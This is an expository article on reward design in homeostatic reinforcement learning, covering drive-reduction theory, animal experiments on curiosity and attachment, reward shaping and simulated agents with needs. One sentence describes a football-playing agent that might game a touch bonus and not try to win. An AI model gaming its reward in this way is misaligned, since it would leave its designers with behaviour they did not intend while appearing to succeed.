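# Designing rewards for artificial agents when no internal need sets them: social approval and novelty

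## Rewards, needs, and why approval and novelty are hard cases

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program, a robot or, in scientific models, an animal) learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. Somebody has to decide how that number is set. For some rewards, an internal need can serve as a guide. Food is worth a great deal to a hungry animal and almost nothing to a full one, and an engineer can copy that rule into a robot by using battery level in place of hunger. Other rewards have no such guide. A compliment does not restore any known level in the body, and seeing something new does not seem to either. A designer who wants an artificial agent to pursue approval or novelty therefore has to decide on other grounds what counts as either, how much it is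 worth and when the agent has had enough.

### How a reinforcement learner works

The rule that turns events into rewards is the reward function. Evolution fixed it for animals; a designer writes it for a machine. The agent's aim is larger than the next reward. It tries to maximise a discounted sum of all the rewards to come,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after, and γ (gamma, the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since most single actions earn nothing at once, the agent also needs an estimate of how much discounted reward a situation is likely to lead to. This estimate is the value function, and the agent learns it from experience.

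Suppose a mouse is in a corridor of three cells, with a piece of cheese worth 10 just beyond the right-hand end, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the cell beside the cheese, walking right is worth 10, because the reward comes on the next step. From the middle cell it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and from the left-hand cell 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If there is also a crumb worth 8.5 just beyond the left-hand end, and the trial stops when the mouse eats either, a mouse in the left-hand cell should take the crumb. If γ were 0.95, the cheese would be worth about 9.03 from the same cell, and the mouse should walk to the cheese instead.

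The mouse has to learn these figures. Suppose all its estimates start at zero. When it first reaches the cheese, it gets a reward of 10 where it expected 0, and this difference is the reward prediction error. A typical learning rule closes part of the gap, say half, so the estimate for the cell beside the cheese rises to 5. On the next run, the step from the middle cell earns no reward but leads to a cell that now has a value of 5, so the middle cell's estimate rises by half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. Over repeated runs, value spreads backwards from the cheese.

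Value and reward are easy to confuse, but experience can correct only value. If the mouse overestimates the value of a cell, experience will correct the estimate. It can't correct the cheese's reward of 10, because the mouse uses that reward to correct its estimates. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out that reinforcement learning theory assumes that behaviour aims to maximise reward, but leaves open how a brain constructs that reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note that in standard models the designer sets the rewards beforehand, and largely arbitrarily. The cheese in the corridor is worth 10 on the first visit and still 10 on the five-hundredth, long after a real mouse would have lost interest.

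### Hull's answer: reward is the reduction of a need

A real mouse's loss of interest may come from homeostasis, the process by which living bodies keep quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and water content within narrow bounds. The body senses each of these regulated variables and keeps it near a preferred level, called its setpoint. In computational work that builds on this idea, drive is a number that measures how far the internal state as a whole is from its setpoints. Drive is high in a starved animal and near zero in a comfortable one.

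Homeostasis alone explains little behaviour. A thermostat-like model can detect a shortage and issue a correction such as "go eat", but as Keramati and Gutkin note, it is hard to see how such a simple command becomes a strategy for finding food in a changing and uncertain world. Reinforcement learning is good at finding strategies but does not specify what they should achieve. It is natural to combine the two, and a psychologist described such a combination decades before anyone expressed it mathematically.

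Clark Hull wanted to know why some events strengthen the behaviour that precedes them and others do not. According to *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019), his 1943 answer starts from four physiological needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An unmet need produces a drive, which Hull saw more as a state of arousal than as a number. Whatever reduces the drive reinforces the behaviour that led to the reduction. Because people and animals work for much besides these four things, Hull added secondary reinforcement, in which an object or event that regularly accompanies drive reduction becomes reinforcing in its own right. This effect fades unless the object or event is still paired with drive reduction from time to time.

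That last clause makes the theory testable. If Hull was right, a taste for company or for new sights must derive from food, water, sex or relief from pain, and must fade once that connection is broken. His rival B. F. Skinner made no such prediction. He defined a reinforcer as any consequence that raises the rate of a behaviour, and declined on principle to ask why it has that effect. Standard reinforcement learning is closer to Skinner than to Hull on this point, because it allows any reward function.

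### Animals that worked for a puzzle or a view

Evidence against Hull began to accumulate before he published his book. In 1930 Henry Nissen found that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a maze they had never seen. Crossing the grid should raise arousal, not lower it, and the maze had never been paired with food.

Harry Harlow, at the University of Wisconsin, gave monkeys mechanical puzzles, and they worked at them without any reward for solving them. According to Ryan and colleagues, his 1950 report contained the first scientific use of the term "intrinsic motivation". It described exploratory behaviour that persisted without reinforcement and lacked the usual marks of drive reduction. Butler's *Stimulation Drives* describes a related experiment in which the only reward was handling an object. The experimenters showed monkeys a board with pairs of screw eyes, one red and one green.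 Only the red ones came out, and a monkey that removed one could keep it for several seconds. Within a few sessions the monkeys were reaching for the red ones and mostly leaving the green ones alone. In other tests, monkeys kept manipulating such devices throughout a ten-hour session.

In his own experiments, Robert Butler shut rhesus monkeys in a dimly lit box with a door that gave a view of the room outside. In work he published in 1953, monkeys learned to tell yellow from blue when a correct choice was rewarded with a look outside. They would also hold a spring-loaded door open for several hours a day, day after day, if there was something lively to watch. Other monkeys were a favourite sight. According to a caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a toy train was a strong incentive and a bowl of fruit a weaker one. One would expect the reverse if looking were a by-product of hunger.

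Defenders of drive theory tried several explanations for exploration. One was that novelty causes anxiety and exploring relieves it. But an anxious animal should keep away, and fear does suppress exploration. For example, a monkey that has just seen a large dog up close refuses to open the door. Another explanation was that exploration is a secondary reinforcer, rewarding because it sometimes turns up food. But *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) reports that a three-day-old monkey looked persistently during its first half-hour in a version of Butler's box, when it had had little time to learn that looking leads to food. The behaviour also resisted extinction (the fading of a response that is no longer rewarded), whereas a secondary reinforcer should have lost its effect.

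The remaining way to repair drive theory was to add new drives to explore, to manipulate objects, and to avoid boredom. Ryan and colleagues object that this changes what "drive" means. Hull's drives arose from a deficit in the tissues, but the new ones involved no such deficit, and the behavior led to no known reduction in drive. Without a deficit, saying that "the monkey has a manipulation drive" is close to restating that the monkey manipulates things.

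This objection is strong but perhaps not final, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Butler himself. Monkeys that had spent two, four or eight hours in an empty lighted box opened the viewing door more often the longer they had been confined. Monkeys in the dark pressed a lever for a flash of light more often the longer they had been in the dark, and their pressing slowed during a session, much as eating slows during a meal. Rats that controlled the lighting of their own cages chose nearly the same amount of light each day. Butler thought this last result suggested a homeostatic mechanism, and he preferred to explain all the findings by a drive for stimulation and for changes in it, without any special appetite for knowledge.

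He may have been right about light, but it is much less clear whether the same holds for novelty, because interest in new things fades differently. A rat eagerly investigates a new object in its cage for a few minutes and then largely ignores it, but a second new object immediately revives the investigation. A full animal, by contrast, is less interested in any food. The rat seems to lose interest because the object is no longer new, which depends on the rat's history with that object and need not reflect any internal level that the object restored.

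### The cloth mother and the wire mother

Harlow's work on infant monkeys was the equivalent test for social rewards. Harlow doubted the usual view in 1958, which followed Hull's theory, that an infant comes to love its mother because it associates her with being fed and relieved of pain. He doubted it partly because secondary reinforcers fade fairly quickly once the pairing stops, whereas human affection for a mother lasts long after she stops feeding her child.

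His team built two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was made of wire mesh. Both were warm. Eight newborn monkeys each had access to both mothers from their cages. For four of them only the cloth mother gave milk, and for the other four only the wire mother did. The infants could approach or leave either one freely, and an automatic device recorded how long they spent on each. If affection comes from feeding, each infant should have spent more time on the mother that fed it.

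Both groups of infants spent far more time on the cloth mother than on the wire one, and the difference lasted through 165 days of testing. Harlow called lactation "a variable of negligible importance". The trend over time is stronger evidence against Hull's theory than the totals are, because infants with a milk-giving wire mother responded to it less as they grew older, even though every feed again paired the wire with relief from hunger.

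Further tests showed the same pattern. Infants that saw a moving toy bear ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother fed them. When Harlow put four of the monkeys in a strange room, the cloth mother's presence halved their distress scores, and they used her as a base for going out to handle the objects around them. In the viewing box, infants looked at the cloth mother about as often as at another infant monkey, and at the wire mother no more often than at an empty box. Monkeys raised with no artificial mother showed no preference between cloth and wire, so the attachment did depend on experience, though not on being fed.

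Eight monkeys is a small sample, but the effect was large and recurred across quite different measures. The experiment shows that one social reward, contact with something soft, does not derive from food. It does not test approval, because the cloth mother could not think well or badly of an infant. It also does not rule out an internal level behind contact. When Harlow separated the infants from the cloth mother and then brought her back for three-minute tests, they clung to her and hardly explored. Harlow took this to mean that deprivation had strengthened the need for contact, as going without food strengthens hunger.

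### What hunger tells an agent

Compared with these cases, hunger determines much of what a designer must specify in a reward. The agent should seek whatever raises the stores that have run low. The size of the shortage determines how much a given meal is worth, and so how much effort or danger it justifies. Hunger also determines when to stop. Yoshida and colleagues note that, on a need-based account, the same helping of food that rewards a hungry animal has a negative reward for an overfed one.

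The same entries are hard to fill in for approval. A smile might count, but so might a thumbs-up from a stranger or a polite lie, and no known bodily quantity rises only with the right ones. There is also no measurable shortage of approval that would show how much a teacher's praise is worth compared with a meal. If the designer replaces the cheese with praise and leaves the reward at 10, the mouse will keep walking towards praise forever. Novelty has the same gaps, although a particular novelty wears off by itself. A reward of this kind, with no regulated variable to indicate when there has been enough, is an unregulated reward. Animals may regulate something here that nobody has yet identified, as the findings on light and on the separated infants hint, but a designer would still have to specify that variable before a machine could sense it.

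An animal inherits a working sense of hunger, but a machine has no needs unless someone builds them. A falling battery level doesn't affect a robot's reward until a designer feeds the reading into the reward function, picks a preferred charge and decides how much a shortfall should matter. The question of where reward comes from therefore arises for every reward a machine has, including food-like ones such as charging. The designer can at least check the charging reward against the robot's behavior, because a robot that values charging too little will stop moving. Praise offers no such check, since a robot that values it too little, or far too much, will keep running normally.

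## How a reward is computed from an internal state

Hull treated drive as a state of arousal, which is too vague to write into a learning rule. Computing a reward from an internal state requires a formula that takes the body's internal levels before and after an event and returns a number. Keramati and Gutkin (2011) supplied one in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, and in 2014 they developed it into a fuller account of animal behaviour. Learning from rewards of this kind is called homeostatic reinforcement learning.

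### From deficits to a drive

Let H stand for the list of internal levels, with h₁ for energy, h₂ for water and so on, and let h₁*, h₂* and the rest be their setpoints. The drive is then

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

To compute it, take the distance of each level from its setpoint, raise each distance to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. If an outcome such as a mouthful of food changes the levels by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

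r = D(H) − D(H + K)

An outcome that takes the body further from its setpoints raises the drive, so its reward is negative.

The exponents can take any values with n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of an animal that is only hungry is the square of its food deficit. The drive of an animal that is 3 units short of both food and water is the square root of 81 + 81, or about 12.7. Successive units of food earn the following rewards.

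| Unit of food | Food deficit | Reward if not thirsty | Reward with a thirst of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 → 2 | 5 | 2.88 |
| Second | 2 → 1 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Third | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Fourth | 0 → 1 too much | −1 | −0.06 |

Food loses value as the deficit closes, and the fourth unit has a negative reward because it overshoots the setpoint. The designer doesn't need separate rules for stopping or for switching between needs. After one unit of food, the thirsty animal would earn about 4.2 from a unit of water and only 0.79 from more food, so it should drink.

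If n equalled m, the drive of an animal that was only hungry would equal its deficit, and each unit of food up to the setpoint would give a reward of 1 however hungry the animal was. If m were 1, the drives for food and water would simply add up, and thirst would have no effect on the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin chose the limits on n and m to fit known behaviour: rats work harder for a reward when it is larger and when they are hungrier, a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

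The formula was built to match these findings, so a new prediction would test it better. Earlier models multiplied the size of a reward by the animal's level of deprivation, so a double portion was always worth twice as much. Under the drive formula, an animal with a deficit of 1 earns a reward of 1 from one unit of food, 0 from two and −3 from three. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing for this rise and fall. The animals would have to be made to finish each portion.

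### What the learner has to keep track of

The mouse in the corridor needed three value estimates, one for each cell. If the cheese gives a reward of 5, 3, 1 or −1 depending on the mouse's hunger, the mouse needs twelve estimates, one for each cell at each of the four hunger levels. Keramati and Gutkin point out that standard algorithms can in theory find the best behaviour if every combination of internal and external state is treated as a separate situation. In practice, there are soon too many combinations to learn.

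How well an agent adapts to a change in hunger depends on what it stores. A model-based learner stores which outcome each action leads to and calculates the action's value when it has to choose, so it can lower the value of food as soon as it is full. A model-free learner stores only a value for each action, with no record of whether food or water produced it. Habits seem to be model-free, so an animal that learned a habit while hungry may keep it up for a time after eating.

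As a rough correction, Keramati and Gutkin suggest multiplying all the stored values by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. They say this is accurate only if every deficit has grown or shrunk in the same proportion. Otherwise it strengthens all habits, so a newly hungry animal also works harder for water. Some researchers have argued that real habits do show this general boost.

### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

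The main result of the theory is that an agent that collects as much discounted reward as possible also keeps its discounted deviations as small as possible. The proof takes a few lines. Call the drive at the start D₀ and the drives after each step D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. Each reward is the difference between one drive and the next, so the discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

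Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its starting drive. As long as γ is below 1, it can increase the total only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives in the second bracket.

For example, a mouse with a food deficit of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9 earns a total discounted reward of 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 8.51 if it eats three units in a row. If it waits one step first, without getting hungrier, the total falls to 7.66. If it lets its deficit grow to 4 and then eats four units, the total is only 6.19, so it has no incentive to get hungrier before eating. With a discount factor of 1, all three plans total 9, and the mouse has no reason to prefer any of them.

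Keramati and Gutkin give the proof for paths that end at the setpoint. The same cancellation works for paths that never end, as long as the drive stays bounded, and it also works in continuous time. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) defines the reward as the rate at which drive is falling, and shows that the discounted total reward equals the starting drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted drive integrated over time. For γ below 1, ln(γ) is negative, so less drive again means more reward.

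One of the journal's referees warned that this "proof" holds only within the theory, since the definition of reward already contains the aim of reducing deviations. The warning is fair and matters to a designer because the algebra doesn't depend on D measuring distance from a healthy state. Any bounded number computed from the agent's state would work. If someone set a robot animal's preferred temperature at 45°C, the agent would pursue that temperature just as efficiently. The result guarantees that the reward favors reducing the drive, but it can't show that doing so benefits the animal.

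Keramati and Gutkin also concluded that animals discount the future because doing so favours reducing drive early. They compare drive to height on a hillside. A walker who has an hour to get from one point to another, and wants to spend as little of it as possible high up, should go down at once and stay at the bottom. Rewards for descending and penalties for climbing produce this behaviour only if earlier steps count for more. If all steps count equally, climbs and descents cancel regardless of when they happen, and the total depends only on the two end points.

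A referee found this a strange explanation of discounting because it solves a problem that arises only within the theory. The referee thought the unpredictability of the future was a more plausible explanation. Keramati and Gutkin then withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation, but a designer who uses this reward must still set γ below 1.

The same referee objected that real bodies cannot take every path. An animal whose body temperature reaches 45°C dies, so it can't learn from the experience. In response, the authors simulated an agent that started 30 units from its setpoint and moved one unit up or down at each step. With no prior knowledge of which direction was better, it was at first equally likely to move either way. Long runs in the wrong direction were therefore rare, and each wrong step brought a penalty that made the next one less likely. In a million trials, the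 agent never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

An agent that drifts from 30 units to 61 survives only if the fatal level lies beyond 61, and the simulation had no fatal level. The method also relies on small steps, which give the agent mild penalties before severe ones, so the agent would get no warning of a sudden harm such as walking off a cliff.

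### The link to reward shaping

Engineers reached a closely related result while working on a different problem. A reward that comes only at the end of a long task is slow to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These added rewards can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

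Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a move from s to s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential is like height on a landscape, where the agent gains reward for going up and loses it for going down. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) notes that the agent therefore gets no net benefit from cycling through a series of states. The bonus doesn't change the best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) or, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the ranking of all other policies by the reward they collect. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, no other change to the reward preserves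 the best policy in every task.

Drive reduction looks very like such a bonus. If the potential is minus the drive, the bonus for moving from H to H′ is D(H) − γD(H′), while the drive-reduction reward is D(H) − D(H′). The two differ by a small term:

D(H) − D(H′) = [D(H) − γD(H′)] − (1 − γ)D(H′)

The part in square brackets is pure shaping and doesn't affect which policy is best. The remaining term is a penalty at every step, proportional to the current drive. An agent rewarded for reducing its hunger therefore has the same best policy as one penalised for being hungry. This also explains the failure at γ = 1, where the penalty disappears and leaves only the shaping, which can't make one policy better than another. Yoshida and colleagues mention the connection in their account of the theory.

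Even if the best policy is the same either way, the difference form is useful because it speeds up learning. When an agent keeps its estimates in a table, adding a potential-based bonus is equivalent to initializing the table with the potentials. A drive-reduction learner therefore starts with higher estimates for states with low drive. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared homeostatic rewards from earlier studies by testing them on agents learning continuous motor control, and the drive difference performed best.

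### Taste as an estimate of what food will do

So far the reward has depended on K, the real effect of an outcome on the body. This is a problem for food, because digestion can take hours and animals learn poorly from rewards that come so late. Dopamine neurons, whose bursts many neuroscientists take to signal reward prediction errors, respond to unexpected food immediately. Some food also fails to act as a reward even though it reduces a deficit. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, rats quickly learned to run down an alley to drink milk, but didn't learn to run for milk delivered straight to the stomach.

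Their solution is to separate the reward from the bodily change. Taste and smell give the animal an estimate K̂ of what the food will do, and the reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

while the body itself changes by the true amount K. The animal can calculate this reward as soon as it tastes the food. Food that bypasses the mouth has an estimated effect of zero, so it earns nothing even though it nourishes.

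A 1969 experiment tested the idea with water. Thirsty birds first learned to peck a green key to get water by mouth. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key gave one group water by mouth and sent the same amount through a tube into the other group's stomachs. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The birds that drank by mouth pecked the yellow key increasingly often and then less and less, while the birds with the tube never came to peck it regularly. But when the experimenter gave different groups different mixtures of the two routes, the total amount of water determined when they stopped, regardless of route.

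In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent pecks more for water by mouth because it learns that the yellow key works, then less because its thirst fades. Ordinary reinforcement learning explains only the rise, and a simple thermostat-like model explains only the fall. Keramati and Gutkin fitted their model to the first part of the experiment and used the same settings to reproduce the second. The agent's failure to learn from water delivered by tube is less impressive, because they set the estimated effect of unseen, untasted water to zero themselves. Real animals may depend less on taste. Yoshida and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Grove and colleagues in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated the body better.

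A second simulation gives a testable prediction. An agent gets 1 gram of food for each press of a lever, and after an hour the amount drops to 0.125 grams. A thermostat-like agent presses whenever its level falls below the setpoint, so it changes from a slow steady rate to a fast steady one. The homeostatic learner still expects a full gram, so it waits as long as usual, gets far too little, and presses in a quick burst until it has made up the shortfall. It then settles into a steady rate, faster than before but slower than the burst.

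All this depends on the estimate being right. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable holds only if K̂ is correct on average. Suppose a mouse with a deficit of 3 tastes a sweetener that has no calories but tastes like one unit of food. The mouse earns 5 for the first mouthful, as it would for real food. Since the deficit stays at 3, it also earns 5 for the second mouthful and the hundredth, and the natural stopping point has gone. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharine as this kind of overestimate. (For very palatable foods they also try a separate bonus that hunger doesn't affect.)

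An animal can protect itself by correcting the estimate. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, built agents that, after each drink, move the expected effect partway toward the actual effect. They chose salt because it allows a clear test. Rats short of sodium like sodium chloride and lithium chloride equally, apparently because the two taste alike, although lithium does nothing for the shortage. The rats largely ignore potassium chloride, which tastes different.

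Simulated rats given a choice of sodium and potassium learned the true value of the salty taste. Those given sodium and lithium learned about half that value, since roughly half of their drinks did nothing to reduce the deficit. They drank more in total and took longer to make up the deficit. When lithium was the only drink, the simulated rats' estimate fell close to zero and they mostly stopped drinking.

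The agents' reward prediction errors also resembled dopamine measurements from real rats. In both, the response to salt was larger over the first five infusions than over the last five. The match is encouraging but hardly conclusive, because Duriez and colleagues tuned the agents to the rats' preference for sodium over potassium and made sodium and lithium taste identical to them. They tested for a difference between the simulated and real dopamine responses and found none, but the comparison of early and late infusions used only five rats, so it could easily have missed one. The halved estimate is more useful because it's a new prediction that an experiment could contradict.

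### Acting before the need arises

Animals eat before they are short of energy and shiver before they are cold. This is hard to explain with Hull's theory, because the animal has no drive to reduce when it acts, and acting may even create one. A homeostatic learner can act before a need arises because it learns from everything that follows an action.

The 2011 paper considers an animal that hears a signal and knows that cold will soon lower its temperature by a fixed amount. Suppose the drop is 2 degrees, the drive is the square of the deviation from normal temperature, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the animal does nothing, its drive goes from 0 to 4 and back to 0, and its discounted rewards total −0.36. If it warms itself by 1 degree at the signal, it goes 1 degree above normal, then 1 degree below, then back to normal, and the total is −0.19. This total is higher because the deviation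 is squared, so two deviations of 1 degree reduce the total less than one of 2 degrees. Keramati and Gutkin show that, for discount factors close to 1, the best response is to warm up by about half the coming drop. If the discount factor is exactly 1, the total is zero for every response, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

Something similar happens when rats receive alcohol, which lowers body temperature. In the experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, a distinctive cue came before each daily injection. On the first day the rats' temperature fell clearly, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that the cue now triggered a warming response. Simulated agents that could either warm up or do nothing learned the same response. Keramati and Gutkin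 fitted the model to the first eight days and used the same settings for the days that followed.

A referee thought Keramati and Gutkin had reinvented incentive salience, a theory in which an animal's present state changes how strongly it is drawn to things it has already learned to value. They reply that, on their reading, the theory can't explain why a rat warms up in response to a cue for alcohol. The rat's temperature is still normal when the cue comes, so its present state gives it no reason to warm up. In their model, the rat warms up because it has learned to expect a deviation from its normal temperature.

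### Why the formula makes agents cautious

A homeostatic learner prefers a certain amount of food to a gamble with the same average, because each extra unit adds less reward than the one before. From a deficit of 3, receiving two units for certain gives a reward of 8. An even chance of one unit or three gives a reward of either 5 or 9, an average of 7. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent could stay in either of two compartments, both of which supplied as much energy on average as it used. It learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply, where it avoided occasional large deviations.

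The formula makes agents just as cautious about losses. From the same deficit, losing one unit for certain gives a reward of −7, and an even chance of losing nothing or two units gives −8 on average, so the agent should accept the certain loss. People, however, often gamble to avoid a sure loss. The 2014 paper lists this difference between gains and losses among the patterns that its drive function does not yet explain. Keramati and Gutkin had already advised against applying this caution, or the formula's other features, to money, social rewards, novelty or any other unregulated reward.

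### Rival accounts of regulation

Other theories of how the body stays stable don't involve computing a reward. In allostasis, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Peter Sterling, the body predicts what it will need and adjusts its setpoints in advance. The cue for alcohol would raise the rat's preferred temperature, so the rat would be too cold relative to the new setpoint and would warm itself. Keramati and Gutkin's model produces the same behaviour with a fixed setpoint and learning. Yoshida and colleagues add that a learner of this kind will accept a larger deviation now to avoid a worse one later, as when a fever helps the body clear an infection.

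The alcohol experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but Keramati and Gutkin suggest a test that might. On their reading, allostasis allows only reflexes, such as shivering, in response to a warning signal, whereas a reinforcement learner could learn any action that helped, such as pressing a lever for warmth before the cold arrived. Learning to press the lever would support a role for learned rewards, though it wouldn't show that the setpoint stays fixed. Keramati and Gutkin themselves suggest that setpoints that shift with experience might help explain drug addiction and obesity.

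On a second rival theory, the settling-point theory, the body stores no setpoint, and body weight is stable because opposing processes balance. In the same way, water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out may settle at a steady level, although nothing in the bath represents that level. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the setpoint and settling-point descriptions are mathematically equivalent, because one can write an energy function for the balancing processes that is lowest at the settling point, and treat that function as the drive.

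The level at which a bath settles can be described as a setpoint only while conditions stay the same. If someone opens the tap further, the bath settles at a higher level, whereas a system with a true setpoint would act to restore the old one. The two descriptions stay equivalent only if we choose a new setpoint for each setting of the tap. A designer who builds in a fixed setpoint is therefore choosing how the machine will respond to changes in its conditions, such as charging becoming easier.

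Karl Friston's free-energy theory holds that organisms act to minimise surprise, where a state is surprising if creatures of that kind are rarely in it. Formally, surprise is −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of the internal state H. Keramati and Gutkin propose that surprise is the same quantity as drive, D(H). The two are equal, up to an additive constant, if p(H) is proportional to e^(−D(H)). A food deficit of 3, which gives a drive of 9, would then be about eight thousand times less likely than being at the setpoint.

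One referee, writing "as the author of the free energy principle", found it "a little self-evident" that one can apply reinforcement learning to homeostasis. He thought it was harder to explain why homeostasis should give rise to such learning. He also objected that n, m and γ are arbitrary, which weakens any claim that the theory shows what an animal ought to do. Keramati and Gutkin replied that the two theories operate at different levels. Theirs describes a procedure that an animal could use, in which reward is essential, while the free-energy theory needs no reward and relies on approximations of its own. They suggested that evolution sets the exponents and the setpoints, and told another referee that the main patterns in their simulations hold for a wide range of settings.

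A designer who uses the free-energy account still has to make arbitrary choices. If drive and surprise are the same quantity, deciding which internal states should count as normal is the same as choosing the setpoints and exponents.

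## Artificial agents given needs of their own

In the basic version of Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an agent's internal levels change only when it acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent has to reach its setpoints only once and can then stop acting. Real bodies and batteries run down even at rest. Several groups have since given simulated animals and robots bodies that also run down, which lets us see how agents behave when their reward is based on need.

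### Bodies that run down

Laurencon and colleagues put an agent on a flat map with four resources at fixed points, each of which restored a different internal level. Moving built up muscle fatigue, and staying awake built up sleep fatigue. Past certain thresholds, the agent could no longer run, then could no longer walk, or could only sleep. It sensed its position, its direction and how far each level was from its setpoint. Since it started with no knowledge of its body, it trained one neural network to predict the effects of its actions and another to estimate its discounted future drive.

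To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers mapped the second network's estimates across the environment for a state in which the agent had run out of one resource and everything else was at its setpoint. The expected drive was lower near the resource the agent lacked. The agent had therefore learned which place served which need, though the map doesn't show how steady it kept its levels.

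The group's 2024 study, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, tracked its agent's levels of two resources, which had setpoints of 1 and 2. At first both levels fell below zero, which would presumably kill a real animal, but the simulation continued. By 6,000 steps the agent was just about reaching the first setpoint, and by 8,000 it was also approaching the second. By 14,000 it walked fairly directly from one resource to the other, even though it chose 30% of its actions at random.

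It is unclear why this agent rested. According to the main text, only the two resources count towards homeostasis, but the appendix also lists a setpoint of zero for each kind of fatigue. If fatigue is part of the drive, the agent gets a reward for resting. Otherwise, it rests only because an exhausted agent can't reach its food. The difference matters to a designer because only an agent rewarded for resting would rest when it had no food to fetch.

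### Walking as a by-product of hunger

Those agents could choose "walk left" as a single action, but in a series of studies from 2021 on, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues trained agents that had to move the joints of a simulated body. The agents sensed their surroundings, their posture and their internal levels, and some versions also received camera images. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, the agents learned to walk as a side effect of regulating their internal state, because they had to move to get food. The 2021 study also tried rewarding agents simply for capturing food, regardless of hunger, but this did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

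Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi applied the method to a physical robot in 2024. The review cites this as evidence that homeostatic rewards are robust enough for real-world systems, but Yoshida co-wrote both the review and the robot study, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

The simulation that comes closest to a test against animal data is about diet. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) simulated a four-legged animal with eight joints that needed two invented nutrients, red and blue. It lived in a walled area with ten red and ten blue food balls. Its inputs were 27 numbers for its posture and joints, 40 for the distance to food in each direction, and 2 for its nutrient levels. Without food, each nutrient level fell from its setpoint to the fatal limit in about five and a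 half simulated minutes, and one ball made up for about 33 seconds of this decline.

The reward was 100 times the fall in drive, where drive was the sum of the squared deviations of the two nutrients. To make training easier, the researchers also subtracted small penalties from this reward for tilting the body and using large forces. Training took up to 150 million steps, or nearly three months of the animal's life.

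They then borrowed a test from nutritional biology, in which an animal gets only one food, with the wrong balance of nutrients, and has to compromise. Suppose it needs 10 units each of red and blue, but every mouthful contains twice as much red as blue. Biologists have described three patterns of compromise, all seen in locusts. They reproduced each pattern in simulation by changing the simulated animal's metabolism while keeping the reward formula the same.

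| Pattern | What the animal eats in this example | Metabolism in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 red, 6 blue | Each nutrient runs down separately |
| Equal distance | 13.3 red, 6.7 blue | A surplus of one nutrient makes up for a shortage of the other |
| No interaction | 20 red, 10 blue | The body discards surplus red, so only blue matters |

Each trained animal faced a range of food mixtures for 8,000 steps, 20 times per mixture, and the researchers measured what the survivors had eaten. The totals mostly followed the expected curves. Giving blue more weight in the drive also moved the closest-distance animals towards the no-interaction pattern. The match with the curves is not very surprising, since an animal whose body ignores red will eat as though red didn't matter. But the animals had to learn to walk, find food and stop eating before any pattern could appear,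 and nobody programmed those skills.

When the food contained a lot of red nutrient, the closest-distance animals ate even more red than the theory predicts. During training, blue balls had contained only blue nutrient, but in the test every ball held the same mixture, whatever its colour. An animal short of blue therefore probably kept collecting blue balls and took in more red with each one. It sensed its shortage correctly and its reward formula was still sound, but it had learned an association that no longer held and could not unlearn it because the researchers had switched learning off for the test.

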